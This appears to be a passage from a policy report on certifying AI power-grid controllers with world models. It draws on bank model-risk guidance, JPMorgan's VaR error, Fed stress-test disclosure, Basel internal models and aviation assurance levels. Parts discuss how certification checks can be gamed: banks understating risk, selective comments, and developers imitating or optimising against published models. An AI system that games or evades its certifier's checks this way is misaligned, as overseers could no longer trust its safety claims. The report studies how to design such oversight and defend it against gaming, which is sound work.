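A vote reduces each model's estimate to a yes or a no, so it discards the size of any disagreement, which can help the certifier decide where to look. If two models have independent errors of around a factor of two, their estimates differ by more than ten times in only about 2% of comparisons. In the grid example from the first section, model A's estimate of the yearly probability of a major blackout was one in 10,000, and model C's was one in 200. Ordinary error would produce at least a 50-fold gap like this about once in 15,000 comparisons, so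 one model probably includes something the other leaves out.

When a verifier finds that a system fails under model C, it can often supply a sequence of events that leads to the blackout. To find where the models disagree, engineers can run the same sequence in model A and look for the first point where line temperatures or equipment failures differ between the two. Past records or a planned outage may then show which model is right about that step.

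Such investigations could improve on a majority vote if they are accurate enough. Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems, of which 100 are unsafe, to the three independent models from the start of this section. The models' verdicts differ on 257 systems, 14 of them unsafe. If investigators reach the right answer 99% of the time, the certifier approves about 0.16% of unsafe systems and refuses 0.4% of safe ones, both well below the rates under a majority vote. If investigators are right only 90% of the time, the certifier approves 1.4% of unsafe systems, about twice the rate under a majority vote.

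When every model passes an unsafe system, no investigation begins. This happens with 2.5% of unsafe systems if the models share half of their errors. The certifier should therefore also examine a random sample of unanimous approvals.

The CDO ratings show that differences in agencies' assumptions can be informative even when their verdicts agree. When S&P had judged a CDO's underlying loans to be riskier than Moody's had, S&P later downgraded it more, and the reverse was also true. Investors saw two matching AAA ratings, although the agencies' assumptions had contained signs of the trouble from the start. Griffin and colleagues recommend that agencies publish their main assumptions, data, methods, fees and any adjustments outside the model.

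A certifier should also collect each provider's estimate before the providers see one another's. The banks that designed CDOs could selectively tell one rating agency about another's preliminary view. Providers who knew one another's estimates might move their own closer together to avoid an investigation or keep a customer, and the certifier would lose the warning that disagreement provides.

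## Independent validation in bank model-risk rules

A certifier who mandates a single world model can still have several independent teams check it. Banks have worked this way for years with the models they use to price loans and estimate losses. US supervisors have long expected people other than a model's builders to test it.

The main text was the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its cover letter. It defines a model as a method that applies theories and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates. That definition would also cover a world model of a power grid.

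The guiding principle of bank model-risk rules is "effective challenge", which means that objective, informed people look for a model's limitations and get them corrected. This takes incentives, competence and influence. Someone checking a grid model would need a reason to look for faults, enough knowledge to find them, and enough authority to keep a faulty model out of use.

Validation has three components:

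- Conceptual soundness: validators examine the theory, assumptions and data behind the model, and vary its inputs to see whether the results change sensibly.
- Ongoing monitoring: they check that the model still works as conditions change, and compare it with other models, which is called benchmarking.
- Outcomes analysis: they compare predictions with what happened. One form is back-testing, which uses a period that the builders did not use to develop the model.

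### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this text with a shorter one, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The table compares the two.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who validates | Generally people who neither build nor use the model and have no stake in the result. Builders may do some of the work if an independent party reviews it | Experts independent enough to be objective. Quality depends on the rigour of the review, not on organisational structure |
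| How often | Before first use, then a review at least once a year. Repeating the full validation at a fixed interval is good practice | Generally before first use. After that, it depends on the model's purpose, method, data and changes |
| Force | Guidance on what banks "should" do | Not enforceable, and no supervisory criticism for departing from it |
| Which banks | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
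| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. The loosening began in October 2025, when the OCC (2025) told small local banks they did not have to validate models every year. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), industry feedback and OCC comments suggested that the 2011 guidance had been working more like a rulebook than its writers intended.

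The two texts differ less on independence than they appear to in the table. The 2011 guidance already called independence a means to an end and told banks to judge it by actions and outcomes. The agencies have mainly dropped the detail about reporting lines, pay and the authority to challenge model builders. They are right that a separate department can do poor work. But a certifier can check who employs a validator before the work starts, which is much easier than judging the rigour of a review.

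The Bank of England still demands independence more explicitly. Its statement SS1/23, published in 2023 and in effect since May 2024, makes independent validation one of five principles. The Bank also expects a named senior manager to take responsibility for model risk. The statement applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. It does not exclude AI, and it suggests that banks consider a model's explainability when rating its complexity.

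### Rules for AI models since April

The US guidance excludes AI that generates content or acts on its own. It still covers a neural network that only estimates loan losses, but would not cover a language model that writes world models. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that general risk-management expectations still apply to the excluded systems.

The agencies said they would soon issue a public request for information on banks' use of AI, according to the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). They were still planning to in July, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). Examiners had meanwhile begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026)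 reports that the umbrella group for state regulators published questions and risk tiers for examiners in September. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners dated 4 November, is the most detailed document so far. Its title is the US administration's term for AI. The OCC suggests basing controls on the consequences of failure instead of technical sophistication, so a simple program that can make payments may need stricter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Uses where failure would be more serious may also need more independent validation. However, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework creates no requirements for banks.

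Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent limits on examiners' criticism of banks, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks. For now, US bank rules offer a certifier a well-developed method for checking conventional models, but no binding standard for validating the kind of AI that might build a world model.

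### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

Little public evidence shows how many errors bank validators find, partly because banks keep most validation reports private. In one well-documented failure, JPMorgan's chief investment office lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives in 2012. The office measured its risk by value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days.

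The bank had introduced a new VaR model that January. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), an account of the bank's own report on the losses, describes a formula error in a spreadsheet that lowered the VaR. The formula divided the change between two rates by their sum instead of their average, which halved the measured change.

JPMorgan had an internal group that reviewed models. The reviewers noted that staff calculated the VaR on spreadsheets and that this was error-prone. The bank approved the model anyway and never automated the calculation. Its report also found that some risk managers had not felt independent enough to challenge the office.

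Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, which summarizes a Senate investigation's findings, says the new model halved the measured risk overnight. Under another risk model, losses could reach $6.3 billion, close to what the bank eventually lost, but a risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage". One accurate warning does not show that the second model was generally reliable, but there were other warnings. The London office broke its risk limits 330 times in the first four months of 2012, according to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going*.

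The reviewers were competent enough to see the weakness but lacked the influence to get it fixed, and the second model's estimate had no influence either. A certifier of AI systems could withhold approval until validators' findings are resolved, and could require someone other than the developer or the provider to investigate when two models disagree.

The 2011 guidance warned that user-built spreadsheets were particularly prone to error. The 2026 definition of a model leaves out simple arithmetic in spreadsheets. A VaR model would still count as a model, because it applies statistical theory, but a bank might pay less attention to the spreadsheets that feed it.

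### Several validators for one model

An independent validator examines the provider's model, whereas a second provider builds another model, which may give a different prediction for the same command. A single reference model of the grid could have three validators, and all forty operators would still get comparable certificates, but any defect that all three validators missed would affect every certificate. Three providers could also share one validator, who might overlook the same kind of mistake in all three models.

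Whether extra validators help depends on how much their blind spots differ. In the earlier review example, the certifier had three units of effort, and each team needed 0.4 units to learn a model. Suppose several teams split this effort to examine the same model. The table shows the chance that all of them miss a given defect, first if every team can find any defect given enough time, and then if each team cannot find 20% of defects.

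| Teams | No blind spots | Unrelated blind spots | Identical blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7% | 26% | 26% |
| Two | 11% | 22% | 29% |
| Three | 17% | 26% | 33% |

With a fixed budget, a second team is worthwhile only if it can find problems that the first cannot. A certifier would do better to pair power engineers with specialists in extreme weather than to hire two similar engineering firms.

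A second team also helps the certifier estimate how many defects remain. Suppose one team finds 20 defects and another finds 15, and 10 defects appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's defects, so it may have found half of all defects, which would make 30 in total. The teams found 25 between them, so about five would remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy defects, and it leaves out defects that neither team could detect.

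The certifier can test a team's rigour more directly by planting known errors in a copy of the model. If the team finds 14 of 20, its estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 88%. Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so the rate for real errors could be lower.

### Examining the design of a grid model

To check conceptual soundness, validators would start by listing the grid model's assumptions, such as whether two lines can fail together in a storm. They would check which storms the data include, compare the equations with physics, and vary the inputs to see whether the outputs respond as expected. For example, the predicted temperature of a power line should fall if wind speed rises and nothing else changes.

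This works well for a model that engineers wrote by hand, but a neural network trained to imitate the grid has no equations for validators to read. In the 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that for some models, measures of interpretability or benchmarking may be more practical than evaluating the theory.

Benchmarking requires another model, so thoroughly checking a single reference model may mean building a second one, though the second need not be used to issue certificates. The 2011 guidance mentions pricing models that are more accurate than a bank's everyday model but too slow to run daily. Validators of a grid model could likewise run a detailed simulation of a few hundred storms, while the verifier uses the faster reference model for everything else. This would keep certificates comparable and provide some of the protection of a second provider, as long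 as a separate team built the benchmark with separate data.

The Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to investigate differences between a model and its benchmark, but also warned that close agreement could be falsely reassuring. The experiments with separately written programs support that warning.

A model is harder to validate when its vendor keeps the code secret. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that buys such a model should obtain evidence of how the vendor developed and tested it, rely more on benchmarking and on varying the inputs, and compare the model's predictions with the bank's own results. The bank should also have a plan in case the vendor stops supporting the model. The 2026 text keeps the principle that banks should validate vendors' models but gives less detail about how.

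Validators who can't see a model's code can find simple errors by varying its inputs, but they can't cover every combination of conditions. Suppose a grid model has 30 inputs, each set to either high or low. Testing all four combinations for each of the 435 pairs of inputs takes 1,740 runs, or 29 minutes at one second each. Testing every combination of all 30 takes about a billion runs, or 34 years. Tests of pairs may miss an error that occurs only with a particular combination of wind, demand and two equipment faults. A bank may have to accept a vendor's secrecy, but a certifier could require access to the code before approval and bind the validators to confidentiality.

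Banks must also validate their own use of a purchased model. This suggests that validators working for the certifier could examine a reference model once, and each operator could then test whether it suits the local grid. An operator in a mountain valley might find that the model predicts wind badly there, even though it works well on average.

### Outcomes too rare to test

Outcomes analysis works best for predictions that people can check often. For example, daily losses should exceed a 99% one-day VaR on one day in 100. If a model reports half the correct VaR, and daily profits and losses are normally distributed, losses will exceed the reported figure on 12% of days. Over 40 trading days, a bank should expect about five such losses, compared with 0.4 if the model were correct. A bank that rejected the model after three such losses in that period would catch the error 88% of the time,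 and would wrongly reject a correct model less than 1% of the time.

A certificate for the power grid concerns a much rarer event, a major blackout, whose yearly probability must be below one in 1,000. Suppose forty operators each run for ten years without one. If each operator's true yearly risk were one in 200, five times the limit, there would still be a 13% chance of seeing no major blackouts. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below the limit, the forty operators would need about 75 years without one. Even that figure assumes that blackouts on different grids are independent, although one storm can hit several grids.

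The records also come from a grid that people controlled. If an AI system runs power lines closer to their limits, a storm that was harmless in the past might cause a blackout. The world model has to predict the results of commands that nobody has given before, and back-testing cannot check all of those predictions.

For models that look far ahead, the Federal Reserve and OCC recommended extra tests over shorter periods, including early-warning measures, but said these did not replace back-testing. Validators of a grid model could divide a blackout into steps and test the model's estimate for each one. Suppose a severe storm comes once in five years, takes down two critical lines one time in 50, and then defeats the backup system one time in four. The yearly risk of a blackout from this sequence is 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.25, or one in 1,000. Validators can check the first number against weather records,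 and use records of many storms elsewhere to help check the second and drills to help check the third.

The estimate depends on the conditions of each test. If engineers run the drills in calm weather, the backup might fail one time in 100, which would make the estimated risk one in 25,000. The method also leaves out any way a blackout could happen that nobody has thought of. Testing the steps is still far more informative than waiting for blackouts, because validators can find a wrong number in one step without a blackout.

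If a bank cannot back-test a model, the 2011 guidance advises it to tell senior managers about the limitation and to consider restricting the model's use, relying on other models or adjusting the results cautiously. But an adjustment can look more cautious than it is. In the earlier storm example, the model put the chance of losing both lines at 1 in 90,000, when the true chance was 1 in 5,000. Doubling each line's chance of failure raises the estimate only to 1 in 22,500, still less than a quarter of the true risk. The model still assumes that the two failures are unrelated, and no reasonable safety margin on the individual lines corrects that mistake.

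A second provider would also have too few blackouts to test its model against. If its model disagreed with the first provider's about linked failures, records and experiments might not show which was right, and the certifier would then have to rely on judgement or the worst-case rule.

### Monitoring and shared assumptions

The 2011 guidance asks banks to record how often experts override the results of a model in use. Frequent overrides, or overrides that keep improving on the model, suggest that it needs revision. The equivalent for the grid would be a record of how often, and why, people or a backup controller take over from the AI system.

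User complaints are a less reliable signal because, as the Federal Reserve and OCC noted, users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A developer would probably report an error that made its controller fail certification, but might never look for one that helped it pass. The certifier therefore needs validators who also examine favourable results.

Validators could struggle to keep up with a model that learns from new data. Under the 2011 guidance, any material change calls for validation. If a provider updates its model every week and validation takes three months, twelve more versions will have appeared before the validators finish. The certifier could approve updates less often, or allow quick approval only for changes within limits that validators have already tested.

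Under both versions of the guidance, banks should consider risk across all their models together, including reliance on common assumptions, data or methods. This part deals most directly with common-mode failure, and the agencies kept it almost unchanged in 2026. But it covers only each bank's own models. Banks aren't asked to find out whether their competitors have bought the same model, so hundreds of banks could validate it properly without anyone noticing how much depends on it.

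A certifier could see that wider pattern by keeping a broader version of the inventory that banks keep of their own models. For each certificate, the inventory would list the world model, any benchmark model and the model used to design the backup controller, with the data and main assumptions behind each. If all three models relied on the same weather records, the inventory would show that faulty records could cause errors in the AI system's certificate, the check on it and the backup controller.

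## One supervisor's model or each bank's own

Bank supervisors have also tried both a shared model and each bank's own. In the United States, the Federal Reserve uses its own models to test every large bank. The international Basel rules let banks use models they have built themselves if a supervisor approves. Both methods help decide how much capital a bank needs, which is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or lenders lose anything.

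### From a recession to a capital requirement

Each year the Fed invents a severe recession, described by 28 variables such as unemployment, and applies it to every bank in the test. The Fed's models project each bank's income and losses from its loans, securities and trading positions. They then project the bank's capital ratio, which is its core capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. Risk weighting counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones.

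Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025) give the formula for the resulting requirement in *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, a Fed staff memo:

Stress capital buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

The dividends are also a percentage of risk-weighted assets. If a bank's capital ratio falls from 12% to 9% in the recession and it plans dividends of 0.5%, its buffer is 3.5%. It adds this to a basic minimum of 4.5%, so it needs a ratio of 8%. The largest banks add a further surcharge. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, an error of one percentage point in the projected fall changes the requirement by $10 billion. Banks that fall short face limits on payouts to shareholders and on executives' bonuses, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*.

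The Federal Reserve both provides the stress-test models and certifies banks with them. Its *Stress Testing Policy Statement* says projections should come from an independent supervisory perspective and be comparable across banks. A separate Fed team reviews the models, according to the Fed's *Approach to Supervisory Model Development and Validation*. A bank therefore can't choose a lenient model, and investors can compare its result with a rival's.

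But anything missing from the Fed's models is missing from every result. For example, Fed governor Michael Barr (2025) points out in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that the test ignores contagion, the extra losses that would arise if several large banks came under stress at once. Barr wants cautious assumptions elsewhere in the models to make up for this, but without a model of contagion it is hard to know how cautious they need to be.

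### Why the Fed withheld its full models

For years the Federal Reserve described its models without publishing enough detail for anyone to reproduce them. It explained why in *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models* (2019), a notice that released some more information. The Fed's first concern was that banks could improve their test results without reducing their risks.

For example, the model might predict losses of 4% on each of two kinds of loan when one kind would actually lose 8% in a recession. A bank that moved $50 billion from the safer kind to the riskier one would then lose an extra $2 billion in a recession, but its test result would not change. Riskier loans usually pay more interest, so every bank that knew the model would have a reason to make the same move. The Fed warned that the largest banks could end up holding similar assets and suffering losses together.

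For example, ten banks might each invest heavily in one type of asset whose risk their model underestimates. Each type has an independent 10% chance of collapsing in a given year. If the banks use different models and choose ten different types, at least one bank is hit in 65% of years, but all ten are hit in only one year in 10 billion. If they all use one model and choose the same type, no bank is hit in 90% of years and all ten are hit in the other 10%. On average, one bank a year is hit in both cases. A supervisor can usually deal with one failing bank, but ten failing at once could cause a financial crisis.

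The second worry was a "model monoculture", in which banks copy the Fed's model instead of learning to measure risk themselves. The largest banks must also run their own stress tests, using the Fed's scenarios. If the Fed's model missed 5% of serious risks and a bank's own model caught four in five of those, the two tests together would miss only 1%, but they would both miss the same 5% if the bank switched to the Fed's model. The Fed was especially concerned about risks specific to one bank, which a model designed for all of them could easily miss.

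The Fed compromised by publishing its most important equations and variables, the loss rates it projected for groups of similar loans, and hypothetical loan portfolios with their projected losses. A bank could run its own model on the hypothetical loans and compare the losses with the Fed's. The provider of a reference world model could similarly publish its predictions for a few hundred hypothetical states of the power grid. Developers could then look for strange predictions without having the whole model to optimise against, although with enough examples they could train a close imitation.

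According to one letter to the Fed, the stress test that a US housing regulator, OFHEO, ran for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was ineffective because the full model had been published. Both companies met the test's capital requirement early in 2008, and the government had to take them over that September. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) found that OFHEO never updated the model's equations while the test was in force, and that its scenario for house prices was too mild. The case is better evidence that a published model can become outdated than that companies will exploit it.

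### The dispute over publication

In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would open its models to public comment, citing changes in administrative law. Banking groups sued soon afterwards. According to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*, they argued that the scenarios should go through "notice and comment", in which a US agency publishes a proposed rule and considers public responses. Goldman Sachs later complained to the Fed that opaque models had made capital requirements volatile. Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, was disappointed that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

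In October 2025 the Fed published the equations, variables and coefficients of its models, along with their assumptions and limitations and the alternatives it had considered. It also asked whether to write the models into its regulations, which would make every correction a change in the law. Barr objected that the Fed should first have asked whether to publish the models, because it could not take them back afterwards.

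The Fed mostly reused its 2025 models for the 2026 test and kept banks' existing buffers until 2027 while it considered the comments. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) called those buffers outdated and said the comment process was already making the test stagnate.

On 30 September 2026 the Fed's board approved the reforms by six votes to one, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Barr voted against them. The final rules largely follow the 2025 proposal, according to 鲍 in a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The Fed will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on any material change to its models. It will use the new models in the 2027 test, according to 吳 (2026) in the Taiwanese news report *聯準會拍板銀行壓力測試改革 資本要求穩定性增五成*.

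From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's two latest results, which it expects to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements. Averaging has this effect if each year's result is independent and equally variable. Without averaging, the yearly change is this year's result minus last year's. With averaging, last year's result is in both the old and the new average, so it cancels out. The change is then half the difference between this year's result and the one from two years ago, which is typically half as large as the change without averaging.

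Averaging makes the requirement steadier but not necessarily more accurate. If the Fed's models understate a bank's mortgage losses by $10 billion every year, so does the average. Under another reform, banks with large trading operations will face two different market shocks each year, and the one with the larger losses will count. This is a worst-case rule across scenarios, but the Fed's models calculate the losses in both, so a type of asset whose risk they understate may look safe each time.

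### Better models or better gaming

The main arguments for publication, according to Aiken and colleagues, are that academics, analysts and banks can find mistakes, banks can plan ahead, and everyone can see whether the test is fair. Some of this has already happened, since two provisions of the final rules came from public comments, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*. But Aiken and colleagues concede that publication could contribute to a monoculture and delay changes to the models while new risks build up.

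Barr's most interesting objection is that comments could act as a "one-way ratchet", because banks will point out errors that raise their capital requirements and keep quiet about errors that lower them. Suppose a model has ten errors that each overstate a bank's losses by 0.1 percentage points of its capital ratio, and ten that each understate them by the same amount, so the errors cancel. If comments lead the Fed to correct eight overstatements and one understatement, the model has nine fewer errors but now understates losses by 0.7 points.

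Developers commenting on a published world model would probably be just as selective. A certifier could have validators examine favourable results and also publish how the accepted corrections have changed the predicted risks. If nearly all the corrections have lowered the predicted risks, the comments are probably one-sided.

Barr calculated that the proposed changes to three groups of models would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion in total. The Fed said in its proposal that changes to another model, which projects banks' income before losses, would largely offset this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because that model would use banks' own estimates of part of their income and costs, which banks would have a reason to make more optimistic. So even a supervisor's model can depend on the judgement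 of the banks being tested. Alongside the final rules, the Fed asked for comments on further changes to how it projects fees and other non-interest income.

The timing in the Fed's 2025 proposal would be useful in a system for certifying AI. The Fed proposed starting each test from banks' balance sheets as of 30 September and publishing the draft scenario around 15 October, so banks would see the scenario only after most of what the Fed would test was fixed. A certifier could likewise require developers to submit their finished systems before it announces the scenarios, such as storms, that it will simulate.

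The other is the definition of a material change, the kind the Fed must put out for comment before using it. A change would count if it moved any bank's projected ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average bank's by at least 0.1. The Fed would measure this with the previous year's scenario and data, so a change that mattered only in a new kind of recession could escape comment. The certifier of a grid model should instead measure a change's effect across a wide range of severe storms, including some worse than any on record.

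Nobody has yet measured how much banks will copy or exploit the newly published models. Barr noted that the proposal acknowledged more gaming but did not estimate its effect on capital. According to 鲍, Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the think tank Better Markets, would stop using the test to set capital requirements. He would use it instead to look for weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banks would then gain less by designing for the model, but the Fed would need another way to set capital requirements.

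The lawsuit also suggests a problem for the held-back world models. In the United States, a developer whose system failed a public certifier's test could argue that the secret model was in effect a rule that nobody had been able to comment on. Publishing the model after the decision would only partly answer that complaint.

### Banks' own models under the Basel rules

The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from major economies, sets minimum standards that each country puts into its own law. Under the standardised approach, a bank looks up each loan's risk weight in a table. A $100 million loan to a company without a credit rating usually counts as $100 million of risk-weighted assets. Since 2004 the Basel rules have also let approved banks estimate how likely each borrower is to default and, in the advanced version, how much the bank would then lose. If the bank's estimates lead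 to a risk weight of 40%, the same loan counts as $40 million.

Banks' own models are less diverse than they sound, because banks put their estimates into a formula written by the Basel Committee, which fixes how strongly borrowers' defaults are linked. Hundreds of banks can therefore disagree about every borrower and still share one assumption about how many will default together. In the power grid example, every developer would estimate how often each line fails, but a single official formula would set how often lines fail in the same storm.

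After the financial crisis, investors suspected that banks' models produced very different results for similar assets. The Basel Committee tested this by asking banks to model identical hypothetical portfolios. In a January 2013 report, the capital requirement for one diversified trading portfolio ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. Some of the difference came from supervisors, who had applied higher multipliers to some banks' results.

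A second report, in July 2013, covered loans at 32 large banks. If a bank had a capital ratio of 10%, replacing its own risk weights with those of the median bank could move the ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction. For example, a bank with $10 billion of capital might count its assets as $100 billion, for a ratio of 10%, while the median bank would count the same assets as $125 billion, for a ratio of 8%. The difference was within one percentage point for 22 of the banks.

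The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, and disagreed mainly about how risky they were. That kind of agreement would be of little help to someone certifying a grid controller. Three world models might all rank controller X as safer than controller Y, but if the limit on major blackouts is one in 1,000 per year, the certifier needs to know whether each controller meets it.

The spread alone does not show that anyone was cheating, because honest modellers with different data can disagree. Better evidence comes from research on banks that had more to gain from low estimates:

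- Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, studied large US loans that several banks had made jointly. Banks with less capital reported lower risk than the other lenders did for the same loan.
- Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found that German banks systematically understated risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. The interest they charged suggests that they knew some of the loans were riskier than they had reported.
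- Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that when a bank's capital fell, its trading losses exceeded its own risk estimates more often in the following quarter.

Calm years could explain why models built in good faith underestimated defaults, but not why banks short of capital made lower estimates than other banks for the same loan. Supervisors had approved the models, but this did not prevent the problem. Someone validating a model once, before use, may find it hard to tell a convenient assumption from a reasonable one.

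### A floor under the models' results

The Basel Committee responded in 2017 with a compromise. Banks could keep many of their models, but their total risk-weighted assets could not fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give:

Risk-weighted assets = the larger of (own-model total) and (0.725 × standardised total)

The table shows how this "output floor" affects a bank that has a standardised total of $1,000 billion and must hold capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets.

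| Total from the bank's own models | Total after the floor | Capital required | Saving compared with the standardised approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 billion | $900 billion | $90 billion | $10 billion |
| $725 billion | $725 billion | $72.5 billion | $27.5 billion |
| $600 billion | $725 billion | $72.5 billion | $27.5 billion |
| $400 billion | $725 billion | $72.5 billion | $27.5 billion |

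Once a bank's models bring its estimate down to the $725 billion floor, a lower estimate doesn't reduce the capital it must hold. But the result can still be inaccurate. If the bank's true risk would justify $900 billion, holding capital against only $725 billion leaves it $17.5 billion short.

The floor also makes a bank's own model less useful as a warning. If a bank whose models give risk-weighted assets of $600 billion replaces $100 billion of loans that they weight at 30% with loans that they weight at 80%, its own-model total rises to $650 billion. Its capital requirement does not change, because both totals are below the floor and the standardised approach weights both sets of loans at 100%. Since only the standardised approach affects the requirement below the floor, the bank has the same reason to look for assets whose risk is underrated as it would under a single published model.

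The EU introduced the floor at 50% in 2025, raised it to 55% in 2026, and plans to raise it in steps to 72.5% in 2030. The United States has been stricter since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which does not let large banks use their own models to go below the capital requirement that applies to banks generally. This amounts to a floor of 100%. In 2023 US regulators proposed to stop banks from using their own models for credit risk, but after strong opposition they announced in 2024 that they would rewrite the proposal.

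A certifier could apply a floor to a developer's own world model, but 72.5% would probably be too high. If the reference model puts the yearly risk of a blackout at 1 in 1,000 and the developer's model puts it at 1 in 10,000, the floor would raise the developer's figure to about 1 in 1,380, so having a more accurate model would make little difference. A floor of 20% would raise it to only 1 in 5,000, which gives developers more reason to invest in accurate models but also lets a model that conveniently understates the risk do more harm. Neither floor helps if the reference model also omits the danger.

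### Self-supply and independent providers

A bank under the Basel rules is like an AI developer and a world-model provider combined, because it builds the model and saves money if the model is lenient. The studies of banks short of capital are therefore good evidence against letting an AI developer certify its system with its own world model, even after a supervisor has approved that model. They are much weaker evidence about several independent providers, who would not gain from a lenient model unless developers paid them or chose between them.

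The Basel system also doesn't usually give supervisors several estimates of the same risk, because each bank models its own loans. Plosser and Santos could detect suspiciously low estimates because they studied loans that several banks had modelled. A certifier who required three providers to assess every AI system could make that comparison each time and check whether a provider gave lower estimates when it needed a customer.

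Banks also have far more data than the provider of a grid model would. A large bank sees many borrowers default every year, yet banks' models still differed enough to change a bank's capital ratio by a fifth. Models of rare blackouts will probably differ more. A certifier could measure how much they differ before choosing an arrangement by copying the Basel Committee's exercise and asking every provider to model the same invented grid, controller and storms. This would need no access to any developer's system, and it would show how much a certificate depended on whose model the developer had used. It would not show which model was right, so it could not replace the test on past storms described earlier.

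## How aviation credits dissimilar designs and accepts simulation

Aviation authorities allow an aircraft maker that builds two separate control systems instead of one to develop each a little less rigorously. They limit how far the rigor can drop, and they ask for evidence that no single mistake could make both systems fail. They also let manufacturers use computer models in place of some physical tests. A certifier of AI systems would likewise have to decide how much credit to give a second world model and what makes any model good enough.

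### From severity to development rigour

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes an accepted method for large aeroplanes in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Engineers work out how each function, such as braking, could fail, and class each "failure condition" by its worst effects. The table gives the approximate probability the FAA allows for each class, and the development assurance level that industry standards attach to it.

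| Class | Typical effects | Highest probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
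| Minor | Some discomfort, or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

A single failure must also not cause a catastrophic failure condition. The FAA treats several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so two computers that might fail for the same reason count as one under this rule.

Failure probabilities suit parts that wear out at random, but a programming mistake is in every copy of the software from the first flight. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket. Its main and backup navigation units ran the same software, hit the same numerical overflow and shut down one just after the other, and the rocket was lost.

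Nobody can test a complex system in every possible state, so the FAA accepts development assurance instead, which is planned work to find and correct mistakes in a system's requirements, design and implementation. The assurance level, from A to E, determines how much of this work the manufacturer must do. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. A level is not a failure rate, so a manufacturer can't claim that level A software fails only once in a billion hours.

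### The credit for two independent items

The rules for assigning levels come from ARP4754, a standard published by the engineering society SAE International. The latest version, ARP4754B, appeared in December 2023 together with ARP4761A, a companion standard on safety assessment. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance based on the new version in December 2024, according to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, while the FAA still formally recognises the previous one, ARP4754A.

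Levels depend on how a system is arranged as well as on how severe its failures would be, as the consultancy Patmos explains in *ARP 4754A Introduction*. Suppose an aeroplane would crash only if its main and backup flight computers both gave wrong commands. Engineers call such a pair a functional failure set, which the FAA Software & AEH Conference's *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008) defines as the members whose misbehaviour leads to the failure condition. A computer that could cause the crash alone would need level A. For two independent computers, ARP4754A gives the manufacturer two options:

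- Develop one computer at level A and the other at no lower than level C.
- Develop both at level B.

Each computer must have at least the level that its own worst effect requires. If an error in the backup alone could cause a hazardous condition, the backup needs at least level B. Adding more computers doesn't earn more credit, because the set must contain one computer at level A or two at level B.

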